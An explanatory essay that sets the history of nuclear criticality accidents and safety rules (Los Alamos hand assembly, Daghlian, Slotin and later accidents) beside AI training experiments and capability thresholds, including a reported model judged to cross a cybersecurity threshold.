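# Criticality safety rules and the risk of crossing capability thresholds in routine AI training experiments

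## Critical masses, training runs and capability thresholds

Criticality safety is the branch of nuclear engineering that aims to prevent accidental fission chain reactions. It began in the 1940s, when American physicists had almost no data on how much uranium or plutonium would sustain a chain reaction and had to measure it. They put the experimental assemblies together by hand, as Harms (2015) recounts in *Course Logistics*, the slides of a training course at Sandia National Laboratories. The Los Alamos accidents of August 1945 and May 1946 resulted from this kind of work. Later experimenters moved to control rooms a quarter of a mile away but still had "accidental bursts of radiation", as Hugh Paxton calls them in his foreword to *A Review of Criticality Accidents* by McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues (2000).

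Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) also learn by experiment. They change a setting or a set of training tasks, retrain a model and test the result. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out" that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the level of hacking ability for which it reserves its strictest safeguards. The evidence had come in over the previous few days.

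In both fields, an experimenter who changes one thing in a familiar setup may push it past a limit whose position nobody knew beforehand.

### Fission and the multiplication factor

When a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron, it splits about four times in five. Each split releases energy and new neutrons, on average 2.5 from uranium-235 and about 3 from plutonium-239. In the remaining cases the nucleus keeps the neutron, and the chain reaction loses it. Other neutrons escape through the surface of the material. Whether the reaction keeps going depends on how many of the new neutrons cause another fission.

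Physicists express this as the multiplication factor, k, which is the number of fissions in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. When k is 1, the assembly is critical and the chain reaction holds steady. When k is below 1, the assembly is subcritical and the reaction dies away, and when k is above 1, it is supercritical and the reaction grows. Shean Monahan, who taught the physics in Harms's course, calculates k for three bare spheres of pure uranium-235 by following 100 neutrons through each.

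| Mass | Radius | Neutrons that escape | Fissions | New neutrons | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 kg | 6.84 cm | 60 | 32 | 80 | 0.8 |
| 50 kg | 8.61 cm | 50 | 40 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 100 kg | 10.84 cm | 40 | 48 | 120 | 1.2 |

These are round numbers for teaching, but the mechanism is real. A larger sphere has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. In this example, adding four centimetres to the radius turns a reaction that dies out into one that grows by a fifth every generation.

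Shape matters for the same reason. A sphere has 19 per cent less surface area than a cube of equal volume, and a long thin rod has far more than either, so a mass that is critical as a sphere may be well below critical as a rod. Density also matters. Plutonium has a bare critical mass of 10.2 kilograms in its dense alpha form and 15.6 kilograms in its less dense delta form.

A reflector is material around the core that sends escaping neutrons back in, which raises k without any change to the fissile material. Water around a metal sphere roughly halves the critical mass, from 50 kilograms to 25 for highly enriched uranium. A bare six-kilogram sphere of alpha plutonium has a k of 0.84, but a thick layer of water on all sides makes it supercritical. Monahan lists water, beryllium and a pair of hands among the things that might surround a sphere.

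Water mixed into the material also acts as a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons. Fission neutrons start out fast, and a uranium or plutonium nucleus is roughly a hundred times more likely to interact with a slow one. Light nuclei slow neutrons best. A neutron loses on average half its energy in a collision with hydrogen, but less than one per cent in one with uranium. A few hundred grams of fissile material in solution can therefore be enough to go critical, while solid metal takes kilograms or tens of kilograms. But hydrogen also absorbs neutrons, and past a certain dilution the absorption outweighs the slowing. Either adding or removing water can thus be dangerous, which is one reason Monahan warns his students against trusting common sense.

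An experimenter can measure the rise in k before an assembly reaches critical by placing a neutron source inside it. Each source neutron starts a short fission chain, and the subcritical assembly multiplies the source by a factor M = 1/(1 − k). At k = 0.5, the neutron population settles at twice what the source alone would supply. The factor is 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99, and it grows without limit as k approaches 1, the critical point.

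### Delayed and prompt critical

More than 99 per cent of fission neutrons, called prompt neutrons, appear almost the instant a nucleus splits. The rest, called delayed neutrons, come from fragments of the split nuclei as they decay, tenths of a second to minutes later. Delayed neutrons make up 0.65 per cent of the total for uranium-235 and 0.20 per cent for plutonium-239.

Reactors depend on this small share of delayed neutrons. When k is only slightly above 1, the prompt neutrons cannot sustain the chain without the delayed ones, so power rises slowly enough for operators and machinery to control it. Once k exceeds 1 by more than the delayed share, the assembly is prompt critical, meaning that the prompt neutrons can sustain the chain by themselves, and power rises too fast for a person to react.

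Physicists measure an assembly's distance from critical as its reactivity, (k − 1)/k. They call the reactivity that separates critical (or "delayed critical") from prompt critical one dollar, which is divided into a hundred cents. For uranium-235 a dollar corresponds to a rise in k of about 0.0065, and for plutonium-239 to less than a third of that. In the table above, k rises by between 0.004 and 0.008 per added kilogram around the 50-kilogram sphere, so about one extra kilogram would take a critical sphere to prompt critical.

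Suppose that k is 1.01, the value Monahan uses for an accident in a tank of solution at Los Alamos in 1958. Each generation has one per cent more neutrons than the last: 1,000 become 1,010, then about 1,020, then some 2,700 after a hundred generations. That sounds gentle until one asks how long a generation lasts. In Monahan's example it is between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a second. His formula for the neutron population is

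n(t) = n₀ · e^((k − 1)t/ℓ)

where n₀ is the starting population, t the time and ℓ the length of a generation. With the shorter generation it gives a 22,000-fold increase in a tenth of a second. This is an overestimate, because the formula counts the delayed neutrons as if they arrived at once. Without them the increase is about 3,000-fold for plutonium-239 and about thirtyfold for uranium-235, which is still far too fast for anyone to intervene. In solid metal, where neutrons cause fission before they slow down, a generation can be as short as a hundred-millionth of a second.

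### How a language model is made

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that are used to predict what comes next in a passage of text. A training run is one execution of the process that sets those numbers. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documented that process in unusual detail in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters.

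Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model starts with parameters that encode nothing and learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web pages, program code, mathematics and scientific papers. The largest K2 model processed 15.1 trillion tokens during pretraining. A shorter stage, mid-training, continues this training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text and lengthens the passages the model can handle at once.

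In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, for example in a sandboxed computer or with a search engine. A checking program scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. The K2 Team did this separately for five areas, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning, and then merged the five models into one, which took a few minutes. Finally, they used supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on worked demonstrations, to address weaknesses they had found in the merged model. For the largest model, the reinforcement learning took 4.7 days and the fine-tuning took 8.6 days.

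Each stage begins from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through training. Anyone who has a checkpoint can try a different continuation from it and go back if the result disappoints. The K2 Team published 380 checkpoints and the logs of 58 training runs for their six models. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller open model that was also released with checkpoints from every major stage.

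Much of the experimenting takes the form of hyperparameter sweeps, which are sets of training runs that differ only in settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), the batch size (how many examples go into one update) or the random seed (the number that determines the random choices in a run). Laboratories run sweeps on small models because mistakes in a large pretraining run are expensive. The K2 Team made their main pretraining decisions in advance through small-scale experiments, and set learning rates by a rule they had fitted across models of several sizes.

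Small runs are an imperfect guide to larger ones. The K2 Team chose its mixture of training text using the test scores it predicted for full-size models, rather than the scores that small runs produced directly. Its recipes also did not always carry over from one model to another. When the team applied its reinforcement learning recipe for mathematics to its smallest model, the outputs lost their variety, a failure known as entropy collapse, and the team had to alternate mathematics with coding.

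Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research computing budgets that went into the final training of released models. Their estimates were 9.6 per cent for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for its competitor MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Three companies are a small sample, and experiments use processors less efficiently than final runs do, so their share of the actual computation is probably lower than their share of spending. Even so, companies evidently carry out many other training runs before the one that produces a released model.

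### Compute, risk and capability thresholds

Policymakers and companies have tried to decide in advance when an AI model calls for more caution. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a predefined point above which additional mitigations are considered necessary. These thresholds differ in what they measure.

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. Such a threshold is convenient because a developer can work out the number of operations before training starts. But the amount of calculation is a poor measure of danger, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, would use it only as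 a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Most of the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that it should not be the only basis for judging whether a model is too dangerous.

A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm, which combines likelihood and severity. Other industries have long used such limits. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled kind of threshold but the hardest to apply to AI, because nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to base their decisions mainly on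 the capability thresholds.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said that stronger safeguards are needed. Some writers count the safeguards as part of the threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve company safety policies, nine of which contained such thresholds by December 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches Critical must also have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The name "Critical" here is unrelated to k.

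A model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also counts if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to qualify. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of attacks on known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the training data included material about those flaws, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only that summer in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web-page code. During that test, Astra also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials under expert direction, it escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands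 on the underlying computer.

Such a conclusion rests on judgment as well as test scores. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's routine tests as proxies, which the company weighs together with expert opinion and other evidence. It treats the result of a single round of elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do, as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. Other developers leave a safety buffer between the test score that triggers a response and the threshold.

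A capability threshold differs in kind from a critical mass. Criticality is a physical state of an assembly, and a bare sphere of uranium-235 of the right size sustains its chain reaction whether or not anyone has measured it. What Astra can do to a browser is also a fact about the world, but people at OpenAI defined the point at which that ability counts as Critical. Their definition uses words such as "many" and "hardened", which someone has to interpret, and they test for it as best they can. They could change the definition without changing any of the model's parameters.

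## Accident reports from assembly by hand, 1945 and 1946

Four criticality accidents at Los Alamos between February 1945 and May 1946 killed two physicists. Two rules that an AI developer might borrow go back to this period: nobody should run a hazardous experiment alone, and nobody should stand within reach of one. The accident reports support the second rule much better than the first.

Enriched uranium began to reach the laboratory in quantity only late in 1944, and plutonium some months later. Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems*, describe how experimenters used these materials. The experimenters measured the multiplication M of a small amount of material, added more material or reflector, measured again, and plotted 1/M against the amount. Because 1/M falls to zero when the assembly becomes critical, they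 could extend the line to predict the critical amount. Enrico Fermi had used the same kind of plot in Chicago in 1942 to predict which layer of uranium would make the first reactor critical.

Predictions of critical mass from neutron counts are poor when the assembly is far below critical and improve as it gets closer. When Hutchinson and colleagues reworked the wartime counts for bare uranium-235, the small spheres gave widely scattered answers. Even the largest spheres gave a critical mass of 50.8 ± 2.5 kilograms, compared with the modern figure of 46.4. Experimenters who wanted a reliable number therefore had a reason to go closer to critical, and in those years they stayed in the room to do it. Some assemblies of uranium hydride (uranium combined with hydrogen) had an automatic shutdown, or scram, that acted when the neutron count passed a set level. The experimenters stacked others by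 hand, with no safety features.

### The Dragon, 11 February 1945

Otto Frisch, who led the hydride experiments, wanted to get a step closer to an explosion. In theory, a chain reaction on prompt neutrons alone would grow fast enough for a bomb, but nobody had yet produced one. In October 1944 he proposed dropping a slug of uranium hydride through a hole in a slightly subcritical stack of the same material. The whole assembly would be prompt critical for about a hundredth of a second as the slug passed through. The laboratory's coordinating council approved the plan. At the meeting, Richard Feynman compared the experiment to tickling the tail of a sleeping dragon, which is how the machine came to be called the Dragon.

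*Critical Assemblies* (Kimpland, Grove and colleagues, 2021) reprints a 1969 talk in which Frisch looked back on the experiment. He remembered a tower about six metres high, held together partly with ordinary mechanics' clamps. The operator had to complete a series of checks before the magnet at the top could release the slug, and the team began each day with dummy drops to test the slug's speed. Frisch worried less about the slug sticking than about it falling before his team had finished adjusting the stack.

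The size of a burst depended on how many neutrons were already present when the slug fell. Fission products from one drop supplied neutrons for the next, so repeated drops gave larger bursts. A typical burst produced around 10¹¹ fissions, but the last one, on 11 February 1945, produced about 6 × 10¹⁵. The hydride cubes blistered and swelled, and the system expanded by about three millimetres.

Nobody at the time called this an accident, and Hutchinson and colleagues concede that it fits the definition badly, because the experimenters meant to pass prompt critical and misjudged only the size of the burst. McLaughlin and colleagues report that no one received any radiation, but Malenfant, in *Criticality Safety*, a set of slides on the early accidents, gives exposures of 25 rep, an old unit of dose close to the modern rad. He adds that the slug twice heated, expanded and stuck in the hole.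 Frisch had told his audience that if the slug ever stuck, his team would have been wise to leave quickly.

### Uranium cubes in a water tank, 6 June 1945

The second accident happened while experimenters were trying to find the critical mass of enriched uranium metal surrounded by hydrogen-rich material. They built 35.4 kilograms of small uranium blocks into a rough sphere inside a polyethylene box, filled the gaps around it with polyethylene, and placed the box in a large tank. Then they let in water, which would act as a reflector as it rose.

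The assembly went critical before the water had covered the box. The experimenters later found that the box leaked. Water had probably seeped between the uranium blocks, where it slowed neutrons as well as reflecting them. McLaughlin and colleagues summarise later calculations in which filling half-millimetre gaps between layers of uranium with water raises k by about 0.02, three times the step from critical to prompt critical for uranium-235. Filling one-millimetre gaps raises it by about 0.04.

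The tank had no scram, and its inlet and drain valves were fifteen feet apart. The assembly became safely subcritical again after five or ten seconds, largely because the water in the box boiled. By then there had been 3 to 4 × 10¹⁶ fissions, the largest yield of the four accidents, and the metal had heated by about 200 °C. Three people received doses of 66, 66 and 7.4 rep, and all survived. The uranium was back in use three days later.

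The experimenters had planned for the water in the tank but overlooked the water in the box, so the accident involved a mistake in planning rather than a slip of the hand.

### Harry Daghlian, 21 August 1945

Harry Daghlian, a 24-year-old physicist who had worked on the Dragon, was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium sphere to form a reflector. The metal was in its less dense delta form, so the sphere had about two-fifths of the mass it would need to go critical without a reflector. The bricks were meant to compensate for the missing mass. Daghlian had begun the experiment earlier in the day and came back at night to finish it.

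Each brick weighed 4.4 kilograms, and the last would have brought the reflector to 236 kilograms, or about 54 bricks. As Daghlian moved it over the assembly, he saw from the neutron counters that adding it would make the assembly supercritical. As he pulled his hand back, the brick slipped and fell onto the centre of the assembly, which went past prompt critical. Daghlian pushed the brick off and took the assembly apart, but about 10¹⁶ fissions had already occurred.

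The review by McLaughlin and colleagues puts Daghlian's dose at 510 rem. The rem is a unit that accounts for the greater biological damage neutrons do, and several hundred rem received at once can kill. Daghlian died within a month. An Army guard in the building, who had no part in the experiment, received about 50 rem. Los Alamos staff repeated the assembly in October 1945 to estimate these doses, stopping short of prompt critical. The review's 1967 edition, written by William Stratton, gives 800 rep for Daghlian and 20 rep for the guard.

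The counters worked and Daghlian read them correctly, but he was holding a heavy, slippery brick over the plutonium when he did so. To respond, he had to lift the brick away, and letting go would complete the assembly. Estimates of how long the brick lay in place range from under a second to several seconds, far longer than a prompt-critical burst in metal takes.

### Louis Slotin, 21 May 1946

Louis Slotin took over the critical assemblies group in late 1945. Nine months after Daghlian's accident, he was using the same plutonium sphere to show several colleagues how to put together a critical assembly of metal, not to measure anything new.

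The reflector consisted of two hollow hemispheres of beryllium. The sphere sat in the lower one. Slotin held the upper one with his left hand, his thumb in a hole at the top, and lowered it until one edge touched the lower hemisphere. The opposite edge rested on the tip of a screwdriver, which he was slowly pulling out with his right hand. The screwdriver slipped, and the upper hemisphere dropped into place. Slotin threw it to the floor, probably within half a second.

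The burst produced about 3 × 10¹⁵ fissions, roughly a third of the yield in Daghlian's accident. The eight people in the room received about 2,100, 360, 250, 160, 110, 65, 47 and 37 rem. Slotin, who received the highest dose, died nine days later. The exact doses are uncertain, since Stratton's 1967 figures range from 18 to 900 rep. In both sets, Slotin's dose is several times the next highest.

Raemer Schreiber, a physicist who was in the room, recorded his observations a week later in a memo to Darol Froman, a senior manager at the laboratory, which Malenfant reproduces. Schreiber defended Slotin against any charge of criminal negligence. He wrote that the radiation monitors were running and that Slotin had provided wedges to keep the hemisphere from dropping if it slipped, but the wedges failed. (McLaughlin and colleagues mention only the screwdriver.) Schreiber also thought that no safety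 device triggered by a neutron monitor could have prevented the accident, because the neutrons had multiplied faster than any device he had seen at Los Alamos could act.

### The rule against working alone

Frisch said in his 1969 talk that Daghlian had been working by himself, "which was breaking the rules". This is the best evidence that Los Alamos already forbade lone experiments before August 1945. Frisch was speaking 24 years later, and he wrongly thought that Daghlian had died after about ten days and that no one else had been present. But he had led this kind of work at the time, so he was in a position to know its rules. If Frisch was right, the two-person rule was not a response to Daghlian's death.

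By one account, a committee tightened the rules after Daghlian's death and required at least two people, two neutron instruments and a written plan for each experiment. Schreiber's memo supports this only in part, and the committee and its three requirements remain unconfirmed. He wrote that Slotin's demonstration had "nominally complied with" the existing rules, and he mentioned both the monitors and an adequate number of observers, so rules about instruments and company probably existed by May 1946. But he did not mention a committee in his observations. He also complained that Slotin had assembled the parts too quickly and with too little thought about the method, and he recommended detailed advance plans for any new assembly, which would be odd if written plans were already compulsory.

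Whatever the exact rule was, Slotin was not alone. Seven other people were in the room, and none of them stopped him. In Schreiber's words, the observers "by their silence, agreed to the procedure". Once the hemisphere dropped, they could only leave. If Slotin had broken the rule by working alone, as Daghlian did, the accident would have harmed one person instead of eight.

A second person can still notice a mistake before it causes harm, or fetch help afterwards, but needs a definite job to do so. Slotin's colleagues had come to watch a demonstration by the head of the group. Schreiber proposed that several responsible people receive the plan for a new assembly well in advance, and that any one of them be able to veto it. He also proposed that every new assembly have one or more observers whose job was to stop any procedure they thought hazardous.

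He also wanted everyone else out of the room. These two proposals conflict as long as people work by hand, since an observer close enough to see a mistake is also close enough to receive a dose. An observer in a distant control room can watch for mistakes without being exposed.

Schreiber doubted that new rules would be enough, because the old ones had not prevented the accident. He recommended a continuous effort to keep people aware of the danger, and suggested that anyone who stopped being nervous about the work should move to another job. He thought experimenters should rehearse the mechanical steps without fissile material and never treat a new critical assembly as a routine matter to finish before lunch. The laboratory later adopted versions of some of his ideas. The two-person rule also survived, though an operator at Sarov in the Soviet Union broke it again in 1953.

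### Why the work stayed manual

According to Frisch, Slotin said that Fermi had given him "perhaps an even chance to survive" the work, and that the remark had shaken him. The story is secondhand, and in it Fermi warns of the odds but doesn't propose stopping. Still, it suggests that Fermi and other senior physicists knew about the risk.

Paxton (1978), in *Thirty Years at Pajarito Canyon Site*, records that the laboratory moved its critical assemblies to Pajarito Canyon in April 1946, after Daghlian's death. An accident at this remote site would be less likely to irradiate people outside the experiment. The move did not protect the experimenters, who went on assembling by hand whatever was urgently required.

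In a lecture that Schlesser (1992) reprinted in *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, Paxton attributed the manual work to "wartime urgency". A good deal of evidence supports this for the first half of 1945. Engineers had to design the big uranium and plutonium plants before anyone could measure critical masses. The physicists at Los Alamos had their material more or less on loan. Frisch's group built the Dragon in a few weeks and finished all of its experiments within three weeks, because chemists were waiting to turn the hydride into metal for bombs. Hutchinson and colleagues add that thousands of soldiers were dying every day, and that nobody could yet calculate accurately when such complicated assemblies would go critical.

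Wartime urgency explains the two fatal accidents less well. Daghlian's accident happened six days after Japan announced its surrender, and Slotin's happened about nine months after the war ended. Some urgency remained, however, because the weapons programme continued.

The experimenters had the means to do better. Some of the hydride assemblies of 1944 and 1945 already had a pneumatic lift that raised one half of the assembly into the other, with a scram tied to the neutron counters. The Dragon experiment had also used a machine to drop its slug. In these respects, the methods Daghlian and Slotin were using in their fatal accidents were cruder than ones their colleagues had used earlier. Habit probably played a part. Malenfant points out that both men were experienced, understood the consequences and were doing work they had done before.

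### The ban and the move to remote control

After Slotin's accident, the laboratory stopped assembly by hand. Paxton (1983), in *A History of Critical Experiments at Pajarito Site*, writes that it banned "direct manipulation" of fissile materials wherever this could lead to a critical configuration, whether planned or accidental. In an earlier history, he wrote that the second accident "outlawed hand operation". Both phrases are Paxton's own, from more than thirty years later, and he does not quote the original order alongside them or give its date.

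Paxton mentions that after the ban, experimenters continued to make measurements by hand at low multiplication, well below critical, in a mock-up bomb that Slotin had designed. The ban covered only manual work in which a mistake could make the assembly critical, so they still had to decide how far below critical was safe.

The Los Alamos scientists needed a new laboratory for everything closer to critical. They protected the operators with distance instead of thick walls like those at Oak Ridge. They put the assemblies in a building called the Kiva, after the ceremonial chambers of the Hopi, and ran them from an old shack a quarter of a mile away. During an experiment they kept everyone out of the area in between. They considered complex robots that would imitate human hands, but settled on conventional machines that could make only a few simple movements.

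Work in the Kiva began in April 1947, eleven months after Slotin's accident, even though the laboratory had rushed to complete the building. The delay gives some idea of how much time remote operation added. By comparison, the Dragon had gone from first construction to final burst in weeks.

Schreiber had warned that a remotely controlled assembly without a fast and reliable way to stop the reaction might have produced a real explosion, because nobody would have been there to pull it apart. "In this case," he wrote, "Slotin was that safety device." The designers at Pajarito therefore required that the machines be able to reverse each step, and they relied on gravity as the surest fail-safe. Falling parts had closed Daghlian's and Slotin's assemblies, but in a typical Pajarito machine a lift raised the core into the reflector from below, so the core would drop away if the lift lost power.

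The first of the new machines, the Bomb Mockup, was built to the size of the Nagasaki weapon. Operators raised its upper half to put in the fissile parts, then went to the control room and closed it from there. If the neutron count rose too high, the halves separated automatically. For the first year and a half, the group used its machines only for subcritical measurements. It first took an assembly to critical in late 1948.

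The laboratory also changed how people prepared for an experiment. Management had to review and approve a detailed set of procedures before each one. One person had the job of monitoring safety, and any member of the crew could stop the experiment if safety was in question. These arrangements gave the observer the authority that Slotin's audience had lacked. Hutchinson and colleagues list further requirements from the same protocol:

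- Experimenters must predict the critical point from subcritical measurements.
- They must bring the parts together slowly enough for a person to react.
- Each assembly must have two independent devices, either of which can stop the chain reaction.
- Work may be done without remote control only if several independent and improbable accidents would have to coincide to make the assembly critical.

The last of these is an early form of the double contingency principle.

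Accidents continued under remote control. By 1978, Paxton had counted eight occasions when a remotely operated assembly at Pajarito unintentionally went prompt critical or exceeded its safe limit above prompt critical. He reported in his 1983 history that radiation from the assemblies had not killed or disabled anyone in the 35 years since remote operation began.

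## Accident reports from later critical experiments, 1951 to 1997

By the early 1950s the main nuclear laboratories had rules for critical experiments, but accidents continued. McLaughlin and colleagues describe 38 accidents with experimental assemblies and reactors, 34 of them after Slotin's in May 1946. Those 34 accidents killed ten people. Many of the reports identify a rule that somebody had broken, but others describe crews who had followed the usual procedure.

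The list covers only experiments that went wrong, so it doesn't give the rate of accidents per experiment or show how often crews broke the same rules without consequence. Lady Godiva, a bare uranium sphere that experimenters at Los Alamos used to make short bursts of neutrons, is a partial exception. It produced well over 1,000 safe bursts and had two accidents. McLaughlin and colleagues give no comparable figure for other kinds of experiment. Their reports are more useful for seeing how an accident happened despite a particular rule.

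### Approaching critical in steps

Experimenters approached the critical point in measured steps, as they had in 1945, and almost every part of that procedure failed at least once.

On 16 November 1951, a crew at Hanford, the plutonium production site in Washington State, had an accident because they did not wait long enough between steps of an experiment. They were using an aluminium sphere 93 per cent full of plutonium solution, with a cadmium safety rod to absorb neutrons. According to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents* (1971), they had finished measuring volumes and hoped to learn a little more by finding the rod position at which the solution would go critical. They withdrew the rod in steps by remote control and paused for about 15 seconds just before the accident. Near critical, delayed neutrons keep the count rising well after the rod has stopped, so the crew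 could not tell after 15 seconds whether the solution was already critical. They apparently moved the rod again, and the solution produced 8 × 10¹⁶ fissions. The burst injured nobody, but it contaminated the test room. A fire broke out before the clean-up was complete, and Hanford abandoned the building.

On 18 April 1952, an arithmetic error led to an accident with Jemima, an assembly of uranium metal plates at Los Alamos. The crew built two stacks by hand and then brought them together by remote control. They had done this with nine plates and then with ten. Two people independently and wrongly calculated that an eleventh plate would be safe. Nobody had drawn the graph that the operating rules required, which would have shown the danger. The assembly produced 1.5 × 10¹⁶ fissions before the scram separated the stacks. The second calculation was a weaker check than it must have seemed, because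 it used the same measurements as the first and whatever misled one person could mislead the other.

On 15 October 1958, a crew at Vinca in Yugoslavia was raising the level of heavy water around uranium rods in steps, to get as close to critical as they could while staying below it. After the last step, two neutron counters levelled off as before. A third behaved erratically, so the crew disconnected it. The agreement between the other two misled them, because both counters had reached the top of their range and the power was still rising. Several minutes later an experimenter smelled ozone and realised what had happened. The six people present received between 205 and 433 rem, and one of them died.

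At Oak Ridge on 10 November 1961, a crew was adding uranium metal or paraffin reflector to an assembly a little at a time, and misjudged which addition would make it critical. Every earlier assembly had stayed subcritical even when its two parts were fully together. After the final addition, the assembly went critical with the parts still 2.7 inches apart. The lift was closing the gap at 16 inches a minute and would not slow down until the gap was 1.94 inches. At full speed, the assembly went from critical to prompt critical in less than half a second. The crew had good evidence that the earlier assemblies were safe to close at that speed, but could only extrapolate from them to the new one.

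On 26 March 1963, experimenters at Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California, had an accident even though they measured every step. They were using a lift to raise a uranium core into a set of uranium rings with a beryllium reflector. Seven steps went normally. The eighth also looked normal, and then the assembly suddenly became highly supercritical. The core was probably very slightly off centre and had carried one or more of the rings up with it. When the rings settled back around the core, k jumped. About 15 kilograms of uranium burned, and another 10 kilograms melted and spread over the floor. The measurements may well have been accurate, but they were of an arrangement that nobody had intended and that could change by itself.

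In the Spert tests in Idaho, engineers extrapolated the chain reaction correctly, but a steam explosion destroyed the reactor core. They were deliberately subjecting a small water-cooled core to faster and faster rises in power to find where serious damage began. They described each rise by its period, the time in which the power grows about 2.7-fold. Tests with periods of 5.0 and 4.6 milliseconds bent some fuel plates and melted a little fuel, much as earlier results had suggested. Nothing indicated that a further step would be different. On 5 November 1962 they tried a period of 3.2 milliseconds. The power burst was very close to the prediction. The explosion came about 15 milliseconds after the burst ended, probably because molten fuel had passed its heat to the water so quickly.

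### Shutdowns that set off a burst

At Los Alamos on 1 February 1951, a scram, the rapid shutdown meant to make an assembly safe, caused a criticality accident. The crew had been measuring how close two masses of enriched uranium could come to each other under water before they went critical. They finished the last measurement safely and scrammed the assembly. Its fastest shutdown device lifted one mass out of the water. On the way up, this mass came level with the other, and the rush of water swung the two closer together. They went past prompt critical and produced about 10¹⁷ fissions.

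Five years later, a scram at Oak Ridge dropped a cadmium sheet into a wide tank of uranium solution only 13 centimetres deep. Investigators think the slightly bent sheet made waves that met and briefly deepened the solution at one point. In a tank that shallow, the difference between critical and prompt critical was one millimetre of depth. Thick concrete protected the crew at Oak Ridge, as distance had protected the crew at Los Alamos.

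By 26 May 1971, experimenters at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow had measured how many fuel rods an assembly needed to go critical in water at different spacings. It needed 1,790 rods when they were tightly packed, but only 260 when they were twice as far apart. After the last experiment, on the tightest packing, the supervisor had the control and emergency rods inserted and the neutron source removed. Four staff members then went in to look at the assembly. While they were in the room, the supervisor ordered the water drained through the emergency valve, which took less than half a minute, instead of the slow valve used before.

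The plastic plate under the fuel rods filled almost the whole width of the tank, and it sagged as the water drained. The rods slipped out of their upper holder and fanned out to nearly the best spacing for a chain reaction. Nobody had calculated how the structure would behave. A technician received about 6,000 rem and died after five days, and the supervisor received 2,000 rem and died after 15. Two others survived doses of 700 to 800 rem with lasting health damage.

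In all three cases the crew treated shutting down as a return to a known state, but it took the assembly through an arrangement they had never measured.

### The rule on unmeasured systems

Soviet criticality specialists had a rule: "Every unmeasured system is assumed to be critical." Until experimenters have measured an assembly, they must take the precautions they would take with a critical one, even if they seem to have good reason to expect it to be subcritical. McLaughlin and colleagues quote the rule in their account of an accident in which a specialist who knew it well ignored it.

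The accident happened on Friday 5 April 1968 at Chelyabinsk-70, a weapons laboratory in the Urals. Earlier that day, experimenters had assembled a hollow uranium core inside a heavy reflector of natural uranium, made in upper and lower halves. Two specialists stayed on to repeat the assembly that evening, although they had theatre tickets. They made one change, filling the hollow in the core with a ball of polyethylene. Polyethylene contains hydrogen, which slows neutrons, but the senior specialist expected the ball to have little effect.

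The senior specialist lowered the upper half of the reflector with an overhead hoist while his junior colleague guided it with both hands. The assembly went past prompt critical just before the upper half touched the core. An automatic system dropped the lower half of the reflector and ended the reaction after 6 × 10¹⁶ fissions. The junior specialist, half a metre away, received between 2,000 and 4,000 rem and died three days later. The senior specialist received between 500 and 1,000 rem and lived for 54 days. He wrote in his log that the contribution of the polyethylene "exceeded the expected magnitude".

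Investigators considered the position of the lower half of the reflector the main cause. The specialists should have moved it down to 20 millimetres above its bottom stop, to leave a margin for surprises, but they had left it at 90 millimetres after the daytime work. They had also switched off the instrument that would have warned them of neutron multiplication. The rules required a third specialist in the control room and a radiation safety officer on hand, but neither was there. Investigators could identify these lapses because they knew how the evening had ended. They could not say how many other evenings had gone the same way without an accident, so their list cannot be used to judge how much each lapse added to the risk. A third specialist might have noticed that the instrument was off, but might not have noticed anything else without it.

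Los Alamos had made a similar misjudgment eleven months earlier, on 18 May 1967, with a mock-up of a compact reactor. Crews usually exchanged fuel elements in stages and took measurements as the core moved into its reflector. This time the crew replaced the fuel along the centre of the core all at once. They took no measurements as the core went in, because results with different elements in an earlier mock-up had suggested that the change would be minor. The change added about ten dollars of reactivity, ten times the step from critical to prompt critical. The mock-up produced 4 × 10¹⁶ fissions, but no one was significantly exposed. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission called the inference from the earlier mock-up "a serious mistake". McLaughlin and colleagues do not include this accident among their 38, so even their list is incomplete.

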